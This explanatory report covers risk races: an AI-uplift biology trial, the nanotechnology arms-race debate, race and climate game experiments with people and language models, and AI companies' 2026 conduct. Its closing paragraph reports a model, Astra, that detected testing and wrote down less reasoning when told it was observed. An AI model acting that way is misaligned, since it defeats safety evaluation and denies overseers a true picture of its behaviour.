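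One skilled person can be more dangerous than a rich cult. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before he could be tried, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got both the anthrax and the expertise from work meant to protect the public.

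AI systems might supply some of the expertise that Aum lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off.

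Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would produce on average about ten successes with AI and five without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

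Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and people with AI got further through most of the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

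The earlier example of will and skill assumed a world with an average of 0.8 people who both wanted to cause a disaster and knew how. If an effect of this size multiplied the number of skilled people by 1.4, that average would rise to 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 2.1. The comparison is loose because the estimate concerns one typical task, and a real attack would need many steps to succeed. The estimate is also based on mid-2025 models, and a better model might give fewer wrong answers.

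A lack of practical skill is a barrier, but some people can overcome it quickly. In the group without AI, five near-beginners completed the central tasks in eight weeks with little more than a search engine, although the laboratory and materials were provided for them. About half of the participants were studying biological subjects, so they were not a random sample of the public.

### The cases nobody knows about

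These examples are public because a defector exposed the Soviet programme, defeat in war let inspectors into Iraq, and Aum's members described their failures after the police arrested them. A programme without a defector, a defeat or an arrest would be missing from the record. A secret programme with a 5 percent chance of exposure each year would have a 36 percent chance of staying secret for twenty years. Nobody knows the real rate, because calculating it would require a count of the programmes that were never found.

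Unpublicized restraint is just as hard to count. A virologist who thinks of a dangerous experiment and decides against it has no reason to publish the idea, so a list of famous controversies overrepresents people who went ahead. We can learn from the four research cases how restraint breaks down, but we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the Biological Weapons Convention. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, points out that biological weapons are less widespread than many people feared they would become, and gives the convention much of the credit. But if most governments shared Nixon's view that such weapons were not worth having, they would have held back without a treaty. Some may also have hidden their programmes successfully. According to Leitenberg, three of Russia's military biological laboratories were still closed to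 outsiders as of 2014, and they could not tell whether the Soviet programme had ever completely ended.

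## Would molecular nanotechnology set off an unstable arms race?

Historians can compare models of biological arms races with what happened when governments built such weapons and gave them up, but molecular nanotechnology has no such record because nobody has built the assemblers that Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*), so they could also build more assemblers. Later designs replace the assembler with a nanofactory, a desktop machine whose tiny arms make small parts and join them into larger products, including another nanofactory. Both are forms of molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, which Umbrello and Baum (2018) note may not be feasible.

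### The case for instability

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, asked what would happen if molecular manufacturing were feasible. He used two ideas from Cold War strategy: an arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a large advantage, and a crisis is unstable if striking first brings one. He expected molecular manufacturing to cause both kinds of instability.

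Advanced assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, and a state could then build an enormous arsenal in about a day. Each generation of copying a rival missed would put it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage, so once one side began, the other would have to follow at once. The build-up would also crowd the oceans and near-Earth space with opposing machines. A thousand times as many devices in the same volume are on average ten times closer together, which leaves less time to react. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other's force before a warning got through.

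The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank founded by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, took up the argument in the 2000s. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix predicted that manufacturing capacity would double in hours and that whoever held a temporary lead would be tempted to strike. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), Treder added that a country could produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbours could not use its current arsenal to predict what it would have a month later.

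Treder and Gubrud both expected trade to shrink as countries made what they needed from local materials. Countries would then have less to lose by fighting, which in Fearon's model makes a preventive attack more likely. But trade also causes quarrels, and in Treder's scenario the United States has one less reason for war because it no longer needs imported oil. Gubrud thought states would find new things to fight over, because nanotechnology could also open up the oceans, Antarctica and space.

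Treder expected countries to stockpile weapons cheaply, whereas Nanotechnology Now's *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing* predicted that stockpiling would be hard because weapons would become obsolete almost immediately. If weapons became obsolete that quickly, a hidden arsenal would soon lose its value, and hidden designs and factories would matter more. A state with a lead would have to use it before it disappeared, but would have less reason to mass-produce weapons.

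Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined. He also thought a decisive lead unlikely, because being early is expensive and countries that spent less would be only a few years behind. States would race anyway, in his view, because they would fear a rival's lead. If such a lead were really useless against a nuclear power, the race would be a stag hunt, in which each side would prefer that neither built up and would build up only to avoid being caught behind.

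Gubrud also described how nuclear deterrence might fail. Automated digging could provide shelters for a whole population within days, and insect-sized devices could disable missiles before anyone noticed. A threatened nuclear power could respond by making millions of warheads in the same factories. Umbrello and Baum expected nanotechnology to help nuclear disarmament but create new dangers from rogue actors.

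### What is a lead of ten doublings worth?

In Drexler's book, a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds has more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Let T be the time that capacity takes to double, and L the time by which a rival starts late. The leader then has

2^(L/T)

times the rival's capacity. Ten doublings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a rival ten doublings behind has about a thousandth of the leader's capacity. With a doubling time of an hour, that takes a delay of only ten hours. With a doubling time of a month, it takes ten months, and a rival three months late still has an eighth of the leader's capacity.

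These ratios hold only while capacity keeps doubling. Drexler's replicators would run out of chemicals, and Gubrud expected the race to slow once both sides ran short of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. Suppose that each side starts with a factory weighing 1 kilogram, which doubles every hour, and that each kilogram of new machinery takes 100 kilowatt-hours to make. Each side also has a power station of 1 gigawatt, enough for 10 tonnes of new machinery an hour. The rival starts ten hours late. With these invented figures, the race goes as follows:

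| Hours since the leader started | Leader's machinery | Rival's machinery | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 1 kilogram | 1,024 to 1 |
| 14 | 16 tonnes | 16 kilograms | 1,024 to 1 |
| 24 | 116 tonnes | 16 tonnes | 7 to 1 |
| 48 | 356 tonnes | 256 tonnes | 1.4 to 1 |
| 240 | 2,276 tonnes | 2,176 tonnes | 1.05 to 1 |

The leader runs short of power after about 14 hours and has lost nearly all of its thousandfold advantage after ten days. A rival with two power stations would overtake it within 35 hours. Energy limits therefore make lasting domination less likely, but they could make a first strike more tempting. Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful attack. In this example, the leader has more than twice the rival's machinery only until about hour 32, so it would have to act quickly.

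It would also need weapons that worked. If a new weapon took six months to design and test, both sides would have more factories than they could use long before the weapon was ready, and a ten-hour lead in factories would give almost no advantage. The side with better designs would be ahead. Phoenix thought standard, pre-tested blocks would let designers ignore individual atoms, much as programmers ignore transistors. He added in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* that a government could prepare designs before the factories existed. That would save time, but nobody could test the designs on real hardware until the factories were built, and an attack meant to disarm a nuclear power has to work the first time.

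The doubling time also determines how quickly a state must notice a rival's build-up. At one doubling an hour, a state that responds within two hours falls behind by at most 4 to 1, but monthly inspections would be useless. Treder thought it would be nearly impossible to know a neighbour's future capacity. Gubrud was more hopeful, because he thought the greatest threat would come from the quantity of weapons, and states could let treaty partners watch for large arsenals and the facilities needed to build them. This would work better for early systems than for desktop factories, which are easy to hide, because he expected early systems to be slower and to need special equipment such as vats of fluid.

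### Gray goo

The best-known fear about nanotechnology is what Drexler called "gray goo". He warned in 1986 that tough, free-living replicators could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. This could happen without an arms race, since the replicators might escape by accident or one person might release them. The danger in an arms race comes instead from machines that do what their owners want.

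In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised their point that systems without self-replicating machines are simpler and more efficient. A nanofactory's machines would be fixed in place and depend on prepared chemicals and an outside power supply, so a nanofactory that broke down could not move away and consume plants.

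Phoenix told GiveWell that gray goo would need a miniature mobile factory, a mobile processor for raw materials, a small computer, a way to gather those materials, and a size too small to clean up easily. Since this combination would serve no practical purpose, an engineer is unlikely to produce it by accident. It could still be built deliberately, and Phoenix thought someone would eventually try. Gubrud judged self-spreading weapons dangerous to their makers and useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. Those drawbacks might deter a general, but they would not deter somebody who wanted to kill everyone.

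The 2004 argument does not solve the arms-race problem, because a fixed factory can also double production capacity by making parts for another factory. Drexler complained that talk of gray goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

Phoenix changed his mind about how to reduce both dangers. In 2003, he thought a single international development programme might be safest, partly because nanofactories would be easy to hide and sell illegally. By 2014, he preferred open development by hobbyists and academics, which would be more gradual and less likely to give one country a decisive lead. But openness would also let more people act alone, so it might ease the race while increasing misuse.

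### Can anyone build it?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction, but that the "fingers" needed to hold them would not fit into so small a space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them bond, roughly as a cell's ribosome does when it builds a protein. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, which limits what they can make. Drexler maintained that machinery could guide reactions without water or enzymes.

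A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and found that theorists could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems, but that nobody could yet predict them reliably. It recommended funding experiments. Drexler calls the recommendations favourable in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, but the committee supported testing his forecasts and did not endorse them.

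Recent experiments support Drexler on one part of the dispute. In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* reported control over both where carbon was placed on a silicon surface and how it bonded there. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a sample. In this method, the probe instead carries a flat silicon chip, and molecules on a wafer below serve as tools. When the operator brings the chip up to a molecule and then pulls the chip away, the molecule may leave a pair of carbon atoms on the chip or, as *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes, remove a silicon atom from it.

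The developer is a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company, according to the blog post *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*. Its first commercial aim was to make documents harder to forge. The Canadian government agreed to contribute $40 million.

Such methods are still very slow. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system used a microscope tip to push 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb pattern on copper. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* reports that this took about 900 moves and more than 25 hours, and that a person sometimes had to repair the tip. At that rate, arranging a millionth of a gram would take more than a trillion years. Useful production would require vast numbers of tips working in parallel, and the arms-race argument also depends on machines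 that can build more of themselves, which none of these experiments came close to producing.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field in its early stages, with a literature dominated by older, speculative papers. The researcher Ben Snodin put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, but stressed that his guess was unstable. Automated research could make the technology arrive sooner.

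### Why has there been no race?

In 2003, Phoenix wrote that molecular nanotechnology would surely become a priority within a few years. He had very little doubt that somebody would develop it within 30 years, perhaps in as little as ten. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks, expected that by 2020, and possibly by 2010, people would know enough to build a desktop nanofactory. Phoenix's 30-year forecast runs until 2033, but the surge of interest he predicted did not come. By 2014, he estimated that the world was spending about $1 million a year on relevant work, unless a secret project existed.

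This neglect is surprising given his figures. He thought a successful programme might cost billions of dollars and that the first products would be worth hundreds of billions. If the cost were $5 billion and the gain $300 billion, the expected gain would exceed the cost at any chance of success above 1.7 percent. Governments may have thought the chance was lower, doubted that they could keep the gains, or never considered the question seriously.

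Phoenix gave two reasons why scientists had turned away: many doubted that the technology was possible, and leaders of mainstream nanotechnology opposed the work because they feared that talk of its dangers would cost them public funding. Their opposition resembled restraint, but its motive was financial. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) called for an "Inner Space Treaty" to control the technology, but none followed. Difficulty and disbelief explain the absence of a race better than restraint does, because states cannot show restraint by forgoing a weapon that they don't know how to make.

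The lack of a race is some evidence that the technology is hard to build, but its strength depends on how likely a race would have been if the technology were feasible. Suppose an observer in 2003 thought there was a 50 percent chance that a few billion dollars could produce a nanofactory within twenty years. If a feasible project had an 80 percent chance of leading to a visible race, and an infeasible one had no chance, seeing no race should lower the observer's estimate to about 17 percent. If doubt and career worries reduced that 80 percent chance to 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

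Gubrud's prediction remains untested. He wrote in 1997 that there was no race and that "no one is even close". He expected one to begin only when assemblers seemed within reach of, say, a five-year effort. *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2008), a review of 59 foresight studies by the Dutch think tank HCSS, found it unclear whether breakthroughs would start an arms race between great and medium powers.

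The forecasters whose dates proved wrong made a different mistake. They saw a design that seemed to break no physical law and were too quick to predict when it would be built. Phoenix also called development inevitable, partly because the technology would be so useful, but usefulness gives people a reason to try and does not make the engineering any easier.

Observers might not notice if that changed. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin expects a long period of development with clear warning signs. But Phoenix thought a secret government programme could succeed in as little as ten years with no warning, because it would not need famous scientists, whose absence from the journals people would notice.

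Gubrud also thought a similar problem could arise without assemblers. If AI could run mines, factories and armies without human workers, automated industry could in effect copy itself, though probably much more slowly. If capacity doubled every year, a rival that started a month late would have about 94 percent of the leader's capacity, so neither side would have much reason to rush into a strike.

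## How do people and AI models behave in experimental races?

Researchers can study technology races by paying volunteers to play a much simpler one, since nobody can rerun the race for the atomic bomb with different payoffs and no state has raced to build assemblers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and put each in charge of a company seeking "technological supremacy". The game is based on earlier models of AI regulation by Han and others.

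In every round, the two players choose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more at once, whatever the rival does:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. After the fifth and each later round it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so players never know which round will be the last. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies get 50 each. A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser does not face this risk and keeps what it earned in the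 rounds.

In a single round, this is a deadlock, because both players earn more if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. The setback can change that over a whole race. If each player makes the same choice in every round, the expected payoffs are:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
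| 60 percent | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90 percent | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe will win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is 99 units instead of 59.

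### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

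People chose Safe no more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, contrary to what the two researchers had predicted before collecting data. The researchers also found no clear relationship between a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, and how often that person chose Unsafe, though they had expected an effect. At the highest risk level, two players who each chose Unsafe in 56 percent of rounds could expect at most about 70 units between them, compared with 118 if both had always chosen Safe.

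People chose Unsafe more often at the 10 percent risk level than at the two higher levels, but the effect of the risk level is not statistically significant when the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal differences. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing the first results and ran the versions on different dates.

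The rival's last move mattered more. For a player who had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent. The effect is smaller, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, in the analysis Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

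### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers did not plan any of these tests of race position in advance.

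Falling behind could still have a larger effect than these figures suggest. Unsafe moves carry a company forward, so reckless players tend to be in the lead, which makes leading look like a cause of recklessness. An experimenter could isolate the effect of position by giving randomly chosen players a head start. Theory does not settle the question either, since in the models of Stafford and colleagues a player who is behind may gamble or wait, depending on how much they would hate to lose.

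To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies. They allowed four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

If strategies A and B earn f_A and f_B on average, someone who uses B and compares it with A switches to A with probability

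1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))).

Here β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. Members also occasionally adopt a strategy at random. With β at 2, a member has an 88 percent chance of copying a player whose strategy earns 1 unit more. Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60 percent and Conditionally Safe when it is 90 percent. The predicted rates of Unsafe choices are 99, 98 and 2 percent respectively, very different from what people did.

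The model fits best when β is only 0.01. At that value, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Simulated players who respond so weakly to payoffs will choose Unsafe at a middling rate under almost any rules. The model shows how copying a rival could keep unsafe play going, but the fit is only weak evidence that copying explains what these people did. The model also has no strategy that depends on who is ahead, so it cannot explain an effect of falling behind.

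### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models in a study published in August. Fernández Domingos and Han were among its authors. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates:

- OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent.
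- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent.
- Google's Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

People chose it 56 percent of the time over the same rounds. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates over the whole race at each level of risk, which the table sets beside the human rates from the second round on:

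| Player | 10 percent maximum risk | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Each figure for a model comes from only ten races. The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but people were no more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent.

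The paper's subtitle refers to the models' "extreme policies". In game theory, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The term "extreme" fits a model that keeps to a narrow pattern of play, often near one end of the scale. Such a model need not be reckless, and GPT-5-nano was far more cautious than people. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, people's games appeared in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

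This comparison is biased towards finding more diversity among people, because the human sample consisted of 340 individuals, while 60 records from one model are more like 60 games played by the same person. Behaviour did vary widely across the seven models. People also played against varied opponents, whereas each model played only against itself, so an always-cautious model never had to respond to a reckless opponent.

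It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17 percent. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so in about a third of decisions in some other stories with identical rules.

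Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they were playing had one of six attitudes to risk. Models made Unsafe choices more often when given the boldest attitude than when given the most cautious, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. Among people, the difference between the most and least risk-tolerant groups was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. A model told to be bold is following an instruction, so its choices reveal little about its own attitude to risk, if it has one.

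### Adding more companies

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with more than two companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

These races do not isolate the effect of competition, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. If all N companies choose Safe, each earns 4/N − 1 units in a round, and if all choose Unsafe, each earns 4/N. When all choose Safe, each company therefore gains a third of a unit per round in a three-company race but loses a fifth of a unit in a five-company race. GPT-5.4-nano's rise from about 54 percent with two companies to more than 80 percent with three is just as hard to interpret, because the study had no two-company race that matched the larger ones in every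 other respect.

Without an assigned attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was in the lead and 33 percent when it was last, as one would expect if falling behind encouraged risk. But when the instructions described a bold executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when trailing (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that, as in the human results, the comparison is distorted because companies that often choose Unsafe end up in front.

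We can't infer from these results how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would decide whether to delay a release. Claude's fairly cautious play is not evidence that Anthropic is cautious, because the model made the choices, not the company's directors. A real AI company has investors, staff who may resign, regulators and a reputation, and it can talk to its rivals. It also has to guess how dangerous its product is, whereas players in the game are told the exact risk. The experiment could be more directly relevant if companies handed competitive decisions to AI agents. The wording of the agents' instructions might then affect safety more than the choice of model, although Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the prompts and settings they tested.

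### When everyone shares the loss

In the race game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. Experiments on climate change have studied risks shared by a whole group. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent.

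If each player pays an equal share of the target, €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 at the highest risk of disaster (90 percent), €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Paying is therefore in the group's financial interest only at the highest risk. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 percent only about half reached it. The failures at 90 percent are the most troubling, because those groups gave up an expected gain of €16 per person. A player who holds back may be hoping that the others will make up the difference.

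A later experiment, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90 percent version and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The players did not share the burden fairly. Countries and AI companies are also unequal, so even rivals who agree on the danger may disagree about how much each should give up.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked what happens when nobody knows how much effort is enough. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target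 and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either exactly €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20.

| Version | Average pledged by the group | Average bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
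| Only the loss uncertain | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to fail. When students knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as much as they had pledged, but most broke their pledges when they did not know it. Disaster was certain in 16 of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold. In the other four, it was at least 80 percent likely and happened every time.

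The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 and everybody buys 15 chips, a student who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student. The 5-cent return brings the total to 20 cents. The chip costs €1, so a student who buys it loses 80 cents on average, although it is worth €2 to the whole group. This meets the condition for a collective-action problem, *d* < *g* < *nd*, with *d* at 20 cents, *g* at €1 and *n* at 10. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

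People can cooperate without knowing the exact threshold. With the same prices and a loss of €15, a student would still have reason to buy the last chip needed for complete safety if the range of possible thresholds were no more than about 16 chips wide. In a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line and found that it was highly sensitive to uncertainty there. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, reports the same general pattern and adds that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

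The students who knew the threshold did much better than the groups of six in Milinski and colleagues' experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to communication, but the two games also differed in group size, costs and number of rounds. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that letting players express their mood and expectations improved results, even in culturally mixed groups, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders. This would be a serious weakness if one free rider could cause the whole disaster.

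### Private risk, shared risk and extinction

The race experiment could mislead anyone who applied it directly to extinction risk. A player who comes second in the experiment runs no risk, but an uncontrolled AI or an engineered plague would also harm the company that came second. Suppose that a rival always chooses Unsafe and the maximum risk is 90 percent. A player who starts with Safe and copies the rival from then on finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 units over nine rounds. Choosing Unsafe from the start leads to a tie and is worth only 6.8 units.

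If one setback wiped out both companies, trailing would no longer protect a player from the rival's setback. The player who trailed could expect 1.7 units, while one who matched the rival would still get 6.8. Shared risk therefore gives a player less reason to hold back alone when the rival is certain to race. It does not weaken the reason to hold back alongside a careful rival, because a player who broke a mutual pause would bear the risk in either version.

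A player willing to gamble a £2 prize might also hesitate if the rival could lose everything too. If so, the race experiment makes people look more reckless than they would be when facing a shared disaster. The climate experiments include harm to others, but their players don't compete for a prize. None of these experiments combines a winner's prize with a disaster that strikes everyone, as most of the race models do.

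Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be disastrous, just as the students in the threshold experiments didn't know how many chips would prevent catastrophe. But a catastrophe in the laboratory cost only €15. If it had cost more than €95, each extra chip in the uncertain range would have been worth more than €1 to the student who bought it, and the game would have become a stag hunt again. Leaders who feared extinction might therefore cooperate even without knowing the threshold. The number of players also matters, because one of ten students could do little alone, whereas either of two leading companies might control much of the total danger.

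### What can a twenty-minute game show?

The people in the race experiment received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, so playing carelessly, or choosing Unsafe out of curiosity, cost them very little. Researchers cannot pay volunteers enough to reproduce the stakes of losing a company, let alone humanity. The rates of unsafe choice in these games therefore don't show how likely a government or firm would be to cut its safeguards.

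Students and online volunteers also differ from the people who run states and companies. Leaders have advisers and more time to think, but they may have won their positions partly by taking risks, and shareholders or voters can replace them for falling behind. It is hard to guess whether these differences make leaders more or less cautious overall. A board might calculate the odds better than a student and still accept a danger that would fall mostly on outsiders, who do not appear in any of these games.

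Simple choices let researchers change one condition and see what follows. When Barrett and Dannenberg changed what students knew about the threshold, the number of successful groups fell from 18 in 20 to zero. This is strong evidence that knowledge of the threshold matters for people like these students, and it gives negotiators a reason to look for clear limits that everyone can check. The race game, however, reduces safety to a button labelled Unsafe. Its players saw every move their rival made and knew exactly how much risk each had taken, which no company can know about a competitor's unreleased model.

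Payoffs alone did not predict how people played, even in a game with two buttons and a printed table of earnings. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, a player who had to make the same choice throughout the race would earn more from Unsafe whatever the rival did, yet people chose Safe in more than a third of rounds. They may have disliked the word "unsafe", wanted to be fair or been confused.

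## Are AI companies and governments racing or holding back?

In 2026, the leading AI companies kept releasing more powerful models while asking governments to slow them all down. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. A company that raced only because its rivals did might well ask for such limits, but so might one that wanted to look responsible or to burden smaller competitors with rules they could not afford.

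### Signs of a race

In 2023, Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened that promise in February 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). It explained that policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and economic growth. The new rule lets Anthropic be careful when it is far ahead but not when the race is close, much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public.

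OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in August after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez, safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

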